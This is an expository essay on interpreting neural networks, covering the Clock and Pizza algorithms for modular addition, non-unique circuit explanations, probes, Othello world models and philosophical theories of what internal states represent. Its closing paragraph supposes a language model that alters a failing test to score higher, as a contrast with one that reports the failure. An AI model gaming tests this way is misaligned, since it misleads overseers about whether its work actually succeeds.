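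Artificial neural networks offer a test case between the chip and the brain. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs, so nobody designs the procedure it uses. But researchers can inspect and alter every neuron. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe this in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* as the kind of access that scientists of the mind could once only imagine.

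The best-studied example is modular addition, in which the numbers start again after reaching a limit. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a network trained on such sums had learned to do them by rotation.

1. Place each number on a circle, 30 degrees apart. 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150.
2. Add the angles to get 420 degrees, which is a full turn and 60 degrees more.
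3. Read off the number at 60 degrees, which is 2.

A network stores each number *a* as a pair of coordinates, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), rather than as an angle. Here *w* is the angle between one number and the next. Adding two angles then requires identities such as cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*, which involve multiplication. The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest for the right answer.

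In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this procedure Clock and reported that some networks used a different one, which they named Pizza. Their networks worked with the numbers 0 to 58, but the 12-hour dial illustrates the idea.

1. Place the numbers on the circle as before.
2. Find the point midway between them. For 9 and 5, this is halfway from the centre of the dial to 7.
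3. See which line through the centre the midpoint lies on. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line between 1 and 7, so the answer is 2.

Pizza doesn't need to multiply the inputs, but it has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 7 and 1, although the answers are 2 and 8. Pizza's score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which is 1 for 1 + 1, a half for 9 + 5 and zero for 10 + 4. Networks get around the problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

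Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the procedures apart. They compared a network that could adjust its attention to each input with one that could not. In the second network, the score for the right answer depended heavily on how far apart the two inputs were. When they isolated single circles in this network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. With only one circle left, the network got 33 per cent of the sums right and failed completely at certain distances between the inputs, as expected under the Pizza procedure. With three circles, it got 91 per cent right. They concluded that a small change in a network's design could lead it to learn a different algorithm.

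### One procedure or two?

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which gives the conditions for identifying a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A network could use one group of neurons to narrow down the first remainder and another group to narrow down the second, then output the only answer that fits both.

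That wouldn't work exactly with 59 numbers, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues found that the networks use a looser method, in which each neuron is active for a range of answers that are close together on its own circle. Since the circles put the numbers in different orders, a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another, and a handful of circles is enough to rule out all the wrong answers. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the dial. To test this, the researchers trained networks of several designs, with one to four layers, and replaced the neurons with simple waves fitted to their activity. This didn't reduce accuracy in a wide range of networks. With 66 numbers, where exact remainders are available, the networks tended to use circles based on them.

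Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and denied that networks naturally learn Clock. They downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each supposed kind, and looked at all the neurons for one circle together instead of one by one. If the network with adjustable attention used Clock, its inputs should have formed a thin ring at this stage. They formed a filled disc, as expected under Pizza, and the two networks looked nearly identical. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave the same result. A network that received the two numbers side by side, without first adding their coordinates, formed a doughnut shape, of which the disc is a flattened version.

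So the claim that these networks had found two unrelated solutions now looks wrong. Zhong and colleagues did measure real differences between their networks, but whether those differences amount to two procedures depends partly on how finely we distinguish procedures. McCracken and colleagues compare two programs that search a network of points in the same order but store their lists differently. We could call these one algorithm or two and still agree about everything that happens in the computer.

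This attempt went much better than the one on the microprocessor, but the researchers had a large advantage. They had set the task themselves, so they already knew that the networks were adding. Someone given only the weights might have worked that out from the circles, but could not have told whether the numbers stood for hours or compass points.

### Forty-five thousand explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether careful work on the parts leads to a single explanation, as modular addition might suggest. They used a network small enough to check every possibility. It had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, and it computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They tried both strategies that researchers commonly use.

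One strategy is to look for a circuit, a part of a network that can do the job by itself, and then work out what each neuron in it does. In one network, researchers found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly. On average, each circuit could be read as an arrangement of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. This total excludes readings that differed only by swapping 1 and 0.

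In the other strategy, researchers start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network where it could be running. One algorithm for "exclusive or" checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another has different intermediate steps, checking for each input whether it is 1 while the other is 0. To test whether some neurons carry out a particular step, researchers run the network on one input, copy the state of those neurons into a run on another input, and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of locating them in the network that passed this test every time, including some for each algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, a 2026 paper on such matches between algorithm and network, likewise points out that agreement under interventions doesn't establish where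 in the network each step takes place.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

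If two circuits can each compute the function by themselves, the network may simply have spare capacity, like an aeroplane that can fly on either of its engines. Cutting away the rest of the network also shows what a circuit *could* do alone, which may differ from what it contributes when the whole network is running. The many possible interpretations of a single circuit are harder to dismiss. If a neuron has low, medium and high levels of activity, we may be able to interpret it as computing AND or OR depending on where we divide the levels, as with Shagrir's three-range device.

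Méloux and colleagues consider several remedies. Researchers could prefer the simplest explanation, but this didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and it seems odd to reject a completely different explanation because it involves one more neuron. Researchers could also require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test. Or they could decide that they don't need a unique explanation. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities and make the same predictions, and they use whichever is more convenient. For someone who only wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough.

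### Reading an algorithm into a network

In bigger networks, a single step of an algorithm rarely corresponds to particular neurons, because the information is spread over many of them. Researchers therefore convert the neurons' activity into new coordinates before they copy anything from one run to another, and convert it back afterwards. Usually they allow only simple conversions, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They proved that if any reversible conversion is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. The proof assumes that:

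- the possible inputs can be listed;
- different inputs always leave different states in each layer;
- every output can be produced from some state of each layer;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The result is possible because an unrestricted conversion can work like an enormous lookup table if every input leaves its own trace. It identifies the input from the trace and then finds a state that will produce the output the algorithm requires. The conversion does most of the computation, and the network could be doing almost anything.

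Sutter and colleagues also tested language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, by supplying the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm identifies the giver and then answers with the other name. With a flexible enough conversion, this algorithm matched the models perfectly, even when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task. When the conversion was limited to rotations, the match became nearly perfect only as the largest model learned the task.

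Geiger and colleagues see this as a new version of Putnam's argument that a rock runs every program. They accept that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, since the conversions let us control its behaviour in the way each algorithm describes. But they deny that all the algorithms *explain* what it does, because a good explanation should also let us predict what will happen in new cases. Suppose a child sees two pairs of pictures and can say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both are mismatched. If the child does this by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, we would expect them to manage with arrows as well as with faces. An explanation that worked only for the faces we had already shown them would be a poor one.

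Results from language models provide some support for this reply. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible conversion on names that were not in the conversion's training data, the match largely disappeared. So testing on new cases can expose at least some bad explanations. The researchers don't think there is a general rule for how complicated a conversion may be. They recommend keeping to linear ones, such as rotations, where there is reason to think the network stores the information linearly.

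Changing a part's activity and watching the output can also mislead researchers about what the part does. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". They add a neuron that registers whether the subject of the sentence is a man (−1) or a woman (+1). The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect what the model writes. A researcher then treats this neuron and the direction of activity that controls the verb as equal parts of a single variable, and copies the variable's value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man. The copied value is higher only because of the extra neuron, but copying it raises both parts by 1. If that is enough to change the verb, the model writes "the man are", and it looks as if the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are". Sutter, Yao and colleagues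 also found false features of this kind in real models, in tests of grammar and two-digit addition.

### When several explanations fit

In the example of the extra neuron, the false explanation and the true one can both pass the copying test, but anyone who traces the wiring will see that the neuron leads nowhere and can tell which explanation is true. The tie comes from the limits of the test. Similarly, the usual methods failed to find an adder that was present in the microprocessor. Such failures don't show that a system's parts leave its function undetermined, because a method can miss something that is there.

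Sometimes no test could decide between two readings of a part's function. Suppose a neuron has three levels of activity, and reading it as AND or as OR fits everything the network does and would do. Knowing more about the wiring then won't help. The parts leave open which reading is correct, but only if exactly one has to be. Someone who thinks the neuron's function is simply to respond at three levels, as Coelho Mollo might say, can accept both readings as partial descriptions of that function.

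Looking outside the network may not settle which algorithm it uses either. The network's training gives us a reason to say that it is supposed to compute "exclusive or", and that an output of 1 for two 1s would be an error. But the training rewarded only the final output. A network that reached the right answer by either algorithm would have done equally well, so its history may be no more help than its neurons in choosing between them.

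## What makes a neural network's internal state about one thing rather than another?

Two researchers can agree about every step of a network's algorithm and still disagree about what its states represent. When a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", some pattern of activations (the numbers its neurons put out as it processes the sentence) leads it to produce "Paris" rather than "Berlin". That pattern might be about the city, the word "Paris", or which word tends to come next in sentences of this kind. Researchers often call such a pattern a "feature", but Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers also use the word for the property the pattern is supposed to represent. This makes it easy to find a pattern and assume that you also know what it represents.

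### Reading activations and changing them

The usual way to read a property off activations is to train a probe, a small classifier separate from the network. To find out whether a language model registers that the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on thousands of sentences and save the activations from one layer.
2. Label each sentence "singular" or "plural".
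3. Train the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone.
4. Test the probe on new sentences.

If a probe can predict from a network's activations whether a sentence is singular or plural, the activations carry information about grammatical number. The amount is *I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z*|*h*), where *H*(*Z*) is our uncertainty about the label *Z*, and *H*(*Z*|*h*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations *h*. If half the sentences are plural, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. A probe that gives every answer with 90 per cent confidence, and is right 90 per cent of the time, leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits, and a better probe might extract more.

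A powerful probe can succeed by computing the grammar itself rather than finding it in the network's activations, much as the unrestricted conversions that Sutter and colleagues studied could do most of a network's computing. Researchers therefore often prefer linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations. They also check whether the same kind of probe can learn random labels, because one that can may be memorising.

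On some theories, to represent something is just to carry information about it, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that such theories explain why probes would matter. But a system can carry information about something without representing it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, imagine throwing block letters into a pond. With the right instruments, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. A single state can also carry information about several things at once. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to an edge in an image. Its activity also carries information about the boundary between two objects and about the texture of a surface.

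To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change its activations and watch the output. They can switch neurons off, as Jonas and Kording did with transistors. They can erase a property by training a linear probe, removing the direction in the activations that the probe relied on, and repeating this until no linear probe can find the property. Or they can copy activations from one run into another, as in the tests on the "exclusive or" networks. If activations copied from the sentence about France change the answer to "The capital of Germany is" from "Berlin" to "Paris", they affect the answer, but we would expect the same result whether they were about the city, the word or the most likely continuation.

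### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, combines these tests into three conditions for saying that activations represent a property.

| Condition | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Information: the activations carry information about the property | Train a probe | The probe predicts the property for new inputs |
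| Use: the network uses this information in its task | Blur the information and leave the rest alone | The output gets worse in the way we would expect |
| Possible misrepresentation: a state can be wrong about the property | Take a case where the network fails, and correct the information | The output improves in the way we would expect |

A change in the output suggests that the model uses the information only if it is the change we would expect. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If blurring the information about whether the subject is singular or plural makes the two words equally likely, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead switches to "was", the intervention has disturbed something else.

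Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical case in which BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we would alter the activations until probes classified "waltzes" as a noun, and see whether BERT became more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. Copying in activations from another sentence would be a weaker test, because it assumes that BERT represented the other sentence correctly.

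It is hard to change what a network encodes about one property without affecting others, since the same activations carry information about many properties. Harding suggests training probes for the other properties and checking that their readings hardly change. But nobody can check every property, and some are so closely correlated that we can't alter one without the other. Harding accepts that in such cases there may be no fact about which of them the network represents.

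Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps versions of the first two conditions but drops misrepresentation, arguing that accuracy doesn't explain success by itself. A driver who reads an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do fine with a map that is wrong about everything else. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein, also calls the misrepresentation condition redundant for its own purposes. Yetman's examples show that an accurate map doesn't guarantee success, but Harding's condition requires only that a state *can* be wrong. The second map is still wrong about the side streets, even if the driver never finds out, and we need some account of what makes it wrong.

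The test for misrepresentation also requires us to know which outputs are better. Harding stipulates the network's task and a measure of success to set aside the question of whether its states mean anything independently of human interpretation. So the test can show that BERT was wrong about "waltzes", given that its task was to judge grammar, but it can't show where that task came from.

### Black and white, mine and theirs

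In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on millions of games written as lists of moves, such as "E6", with no information about the board, the discs or the rules. At its best, the model produced legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. Yetman stresses a further test, in which the researchers retrained the network on data that left out a quarter of the tree of possible games. It still scored 99.98 per cent on ordinary games, so it wasn't just looking up games it had seen.

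*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a search for a record of the board inside the network. The researchers trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with an extra layer did well. When the researchers altered the activations to match a different board, the network's moves changed accordingly. The network seemed to keep track of the board in a complicated code.

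The code was complicated only because of the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "theirs", meaning the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent, and linear probes then worked. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes on an eight-layer network scored about 75 per cent at every layer with the old labels, but 91 per cent at the first layer and 99.5 per cent at the last with the new ones.

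A little algebra explains the difference. For each square, let *m* be 1 if the disc is mine, −1 if it is theirs and 0 if there is none. Let *p* be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Let *c* be 1 for a black disc, −1 for a white one and 0 for none. Then *c* = *pm*. A linear probe can only add, so if the network stores *m* and *p* separately, the probe can't multiply them to get the colour. It can still identify the empty squares. About 54 per cent of squares have discs, averaged over a game, so a probe that identified every empty square but got the colour of a disc right only half the time would score about 73 per cent, which is close to the accuracy the researchers found.

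The same equation lets anyone who knows whose turn it is convert one set of labels into the other, so the two sets carry the same information. Harding's information condition therefore doesn't distinguish between them, at least if we allow probes that multiply.

### Found in the network or supplied by the game?

The better labels were partly a discovery. The researchers began with the labels people use when they look at a board, and the linear probes failed. If the researchers had only been reading their own assumptions into the network, which Smith called an inscription error, the probes would probably have worked with those first labels.

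A probe with an extra layer can read the colours too, but the argument for preferring linear probes is that later layers of the network also begin by taking weighted sums, so they can easily read whatever a linear probe can. Nanda and colleagues also controlled the network's moves just by adding vectors to its activations. The vector that makes a disc "mine" makes it black on Black's turn and white on White's, so a researcher who thinks in colours has to reverse the vector after every move to produce the same colour.

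Training would produce this arrangement because Othello's rules are the same for both players, so a network that records discs relative to the player about to move can use one procedure on every turn. In this sense, the researchers found a distinction that came from the network's task.

But the label "mine" implies more than the experiments support. The network owns no discs and isn't trying to win. Its states might be about the discs of whichever side moves next, or only about lists of moves. Someone could invent a card game with 64 cards whose legal plays matched Othello's one for one. The written records of the two games could be identical, and so could networks trained on them. The researchers found a structure with 64 places, each with three possible values, and they knew it was a board because they had taken the records from Othello.

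The Othello network also illustrates the difference between containing information and using it. *Linear Latent World Models* reports that a linear probe could read the board state even from a network with one layer, but according to Millière and Buckner, shallow networks didn't use this information to choose their moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the search for board representations in several larger models, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral, and reported stronger evidence than the original study.

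### Reading larger models

Language models are harder to interpret, because nobody has a complete list of what their states might be about. Interventions still give some support to the idea that they keep track of situations. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment with models trained on instructions for imaginary chemistry. Two texts each described someone draining a different beaker. The researchers combined activations from both texts to imply that both beakers were empty, which neither text said. The model then wrote instructions that fitted two empty beakers more often than when it had either text alone, though not always. The beakers were imaginary, so we can't find out what these states were about by tracing them back to their causes.

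Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to trace whole chains of reasoning by building a simplified copy of a Claude model from features that are easier to interpret than neurons. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) discusses the results. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers found one cluster of features for Texas and another for capitals, which together led to "Austin". They tested these links by intervening. But they had grouped the features and named the clusters by hand, and the method gave an interpretable picture for only about 35 per cent of prompts.

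Pafla and colleagues see a risk of inscription errors here. The interventions reduce this risk, since finding that a cluster named "Texas" had no effect on the answer would have cast doubt on that name. Some risk remains because an intervention tests whether a cluster affects the answer in the expected way, and several names may fit the same effects. This adds to the problem of non-uniqueness that Méloux and colleagues found in much smaller networks.

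Even if a model correctly reported that one of its states was about Texas, we would still have to explain what makes the words in its report about Texas. Models may also lack direct access to what their states are about. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted patterns in models' activations and tested whether the models could detect them. According to Williams and colleagues, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald replied in 2026 that the results show only that models can detect a change, not that they have direct access to the planted state's content.

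### Where content might come from

To decide whether the state behind "Paris" is about the city, we need a theory of what determines what a state is about. A researcher would look in very different places depending on which theory they used.

| What fixes content | Why the state would be about the city | What to examine besides weights and activations |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training strengthened the state because it helped to produce answers that were true of the city | The training data, the rewards and the people who gave them |
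| The language community | The model took the name "Paris" from people who use it for the city | Where the text came from, and how speakers use and pass on the name |
| Correspondence of structure | Its relations to other states match the city's relations to other places | The places themselves, measured independently |
| Internal relations alone | Its position among the model's other states would fit nothing else | In principle nothing, but in practice other networks whose contents we already know |
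| Interaction with users | People rely on the state's effects when they deal with the city, and correct them | How people use, question and repair the system |

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière look for the answer in training, much as teleosemantics looks for it in natural selection. But a language model's basic training rewards it only for predicting text, so its states may have only the job of helping it do that. Their solution, as Harding explains it, is that the model must also have a task that involves the world. After basic training, developers often tune models by rewarding answers that people prefer. If people prefer true answers, this favours states that help the model get facts about the world right.

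However, people reward the answers they believe to be true. If they are right 95 times in 100, a state that tracks the facts and a state that tracks people's opinions earn the same reward in those 95 cases, but the state that tracks opinions earns more in the other five. So the record of rewards may suggest that a state is about what people believe about Paris, and a researcher would need to know how often the facts and opinions differed and whether training could pick up the difference. It is also unclear which training counts. Harding points out that models go through several stages with different goals, and that people keep the more successful models and drop the others. An owner might then put the model to a new use, as with Dennett's coin detector in Panama.

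The language community offers a more direct connection between a language model and Paris. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) describe Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen's view, which draws on Hilary Putnam's idea that a word's meaning depends partly on other speakers. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms when he said "elm" because he got the word from a community where some people could tell them apart. A language model has never been to Paris, but it learned the name from texts by people who had been there or had learned the name from others. Its word may therefore refer to the city. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the related view that a system's output can have content even if the system has no mental states.

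One worry is that people who borrow a name normally intend to use it as others do, and it isn't obvious what would count as such an intention in a language model. The theory also explains what a word is about better than it explains what the internal state behind the word is about. No community has a word for the Othello network's states, and we can't tell from the practice of calling a city "Paris" which of a model's thousands of overlapping patterns is about that city. The community's usage also changes. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an estimate that authors used language models on at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. If people pick up ways of speaking from models, the models will help set the usage that gives the models' own words meaning.

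### Structure, with and without a world to match

A map is about a city partly because the distances between its marks match the distances between the streets. Yetman describes an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick looked for a similar match in how a language model represents colour. They showed the model sixty examples of colour names paired with numerical codes, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent when they paired the codes and names at random. When they rotated the codes, so that each name had a new code but the relations between the colours stayed the same, the model scored 36 per cent.

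This is good evidence that the model used the relations between colours. It also shows that those relations don't determine the pairing, because the rotated pairing has the same structure as the true one. Only the sixty examples, which came from outside the model, determined which pairing it used.

Matching structures can also arise by chance. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that as AI models grow, the pattern of similarities among one model's internal states becomes more like the pattern in another's, even when one model handles text and the other images. They suggested that the models were all approaching the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren object that agreement between two models doesn't show what either model's states are about. They also cite a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that bigger models produce more accidental matches. After correcting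 for this, Gröger's team found that much of the agreement disappeared, although some local agreement remained. Shea requires of brain states that the system use the relation in carrying out a task. The same requirement would exclude accidental matches here too, but a researcher would then have to examine the task as well as the two structures.

*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) tries to explain what an internal state is about without matching it to anything in the outside world. The same string of bits can be a picture or a song, depending on the program that opens it. But Lässig argues that a brain state in which someone sees a red square couldn't equally well be one in which they see a green triangle. If experience depends only on the brain, something in the brain must make its states unambiguous, and Lässig suggests that it is their relations to one another.

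To test the idea, Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with one output neuron for each of the ten digits. Lässig shuffled these neurons, measured how similar each one's incoming weights were to those of the others, and compared the result with the average for five networks whose neurons were in a known order. Of the 3,628,800 possible pairings, the best match identified every neuron correctly in networks trained with dropout, a method that switches off random neurons during training. In networks trained without dropout, it identified 38 per cent correctly, against 10 per cent for guessing, although both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well. With only two neurons, the method did no better than guessing, because the similarity between them is the same in both directions.

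Lässig anticipates the objection that the five reference networks are an outside key, like the program that opens the file, and replies that they reveal a structure already in the network rather than impose one. That seems right about the structure, but not about what it represents. Suppose someone trained the same kind of network on mirror images of the digits. Every input in these networks connects to every neuron in the next layer, so the training doesn't depend on which pixels are next to each other. The output neurons would end up with the same kind of similarities, and Lässig's method would label a neuron "3" whether it responded to 3s or to mirrored 3s. To find out which, we would have to look at how the camera was connected.

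Lässig accepts that the results depend on a context, including the kind of data the network learned from, but hopes that a decoder trained on many networks could work out the context too. In support, Lässig shows that the weights alone are enough to tell whether a network was trained on digits or on pictures of clothes, with 99.8 per cent accuracy for dropout networks. The mirror images suggest that a decoder still could not recover some of the context.

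### Meaning made in use

Pafla and colleagues write about how to explain AI systems to users. They start from what people do with a system and hold that meaning arises in use, which also suggests an answer about what an internal state is about. They imagine a clinic that uses a points score to decide which patients with chest pain to fast-track. An abnormal heart trace and raised troponin (a sign of damage to the heart muscle) each add 1 point, being over 65 adds half a point, and a clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1. Patients with at least 2 points are fast-tracked. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points. When a blood test shows raised troponin, the nurse changes one entry, the score rises to 2.5, and the patient is fast-tracked.

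On this approach, the entry is about troponin because staff fill it in from the blood test, act on it and can challenge it. The clinic then adds a chatbot, which also mentions troponin in its reasons. But when a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, the chatbot says that depends on the overall picture. Pafla and colleagues conclude that it gives the staff nothing stable to check or correct. A researcher using their approach would have to spend time in the clinic to study the chatbot's content.

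This explains the entry on the form very well, but it explains much less about states that nobody works with. The Othello network's record of the board guided its moves before any researcher had looked for it. If the record got its content only when people began to work with it, we couldn't explain the network's earlier legal moves by saying that it was tracking the game.

### Could the standard be the machine's own?

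According to most of these theories, a state can be wrong even if being wrong makes no difference to the network. The philosopher John Haugeland thought such cases lacked something essential. He wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". In the essay *Truth and Rule-Following* (1998), he developed this complaint into a theory of what it takes to think about objects at all.

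Haugeland's main example is chess. If a rook moves diagonally, a player has to look again, object or put the piece back, rather than just note the move and carry on. If such things kept happening and nobody could stop them, the player would have to give up the game. Haugeland thought scientists treat their results similarly. When they get a measurement that their theory rules out, they check the instruments, then question the theory, and may eventually abandon it. He held that thinking about rooks or electrons requires this commitment to a standard, and that nobody can have it on someone else's behalf.

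Haugeland didn't think that selected functions were enough to settle what a state is about. He imagined birds that had evolved to avoid yellow butterflies because the yellow ones around them were usually poisonous. A bird that avoids a harmless yellow butterfly has done what evolution equipped it to do. Millikan could say that the bird's signal was about poison and was false, but Haugeland would answer that nothing in the bird holds it to that standard.

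The Othello network fails Haugeland's test. When it produces an illegal move, it doesn't object or try again. A training program corrected its weights after mistakes, but nothing corrected them once training ended. Pafla and colleagues similarly argue that language models lack "skin in the game" because they aren't accountable for what they do, and that more data and longer prompts won't change this.

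A language model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and fixes the fault is a harder case, because it detects and corrects a mistake. The bacterium that followed a bar magnet to its death could not do that. Haugeland could reply that the model applies whatever standard its instructions contain. If it is told that rooks may move diagonally, it will probably play on. But a person trying out a variant of chess will do the same, and that doesn't show that the person has no commitment to getting things right.

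Some philosophers would say that Haugeland requires too much. If only a committed thinker can represent objects, then frogs and hamsters can't, and perhaps babies can't either. Haugeland accepted that animals don't think about objects in his sense. Anyone who finds this implausible can say that a state needs only a function to have content, and that commitment matters for other questions, such as whether we should trust a system's judgement or hold it responsible. On that view, the network's states could be about the Othello board although the network has no such commitment.

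Commitment also doesn't tell us *which* standard a thinker is committed to. Kripke's sceptic could ask whether the chess player is committed to the rules of chess or to rules that allow diagonal rooks after the year 2100. Haugeland's best answer is probably that the commitment lies in what players do when something goes wrong, and not in a formula in their heads. But then it would be possible in principle for a machine to have it. Haugeland himself was complaining about the computers he knew, and he didn't argue that no machine could ever care. (Lerchner, who thinks that a program depends on a conscious mapmaker, would deny that a machine could care just by running one.)

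People learn to care about mistakes largely from others who correct them, and we don't conclude that the standard isn't theirs. So even if a language model checks its work only because training rewarded checking, the standard may still be its own. It would be more informative to see what a model does when getting something right means a lower score. Suppose that its program keeps failing a test, and it could score higher by altering the test. If it does so, it has kept only to the standard of the score. But if it reports the failure, in many different situations and without being instructed to, it is doing at least part of what Haugeland's chess player does on seeing the rook move diagonally.
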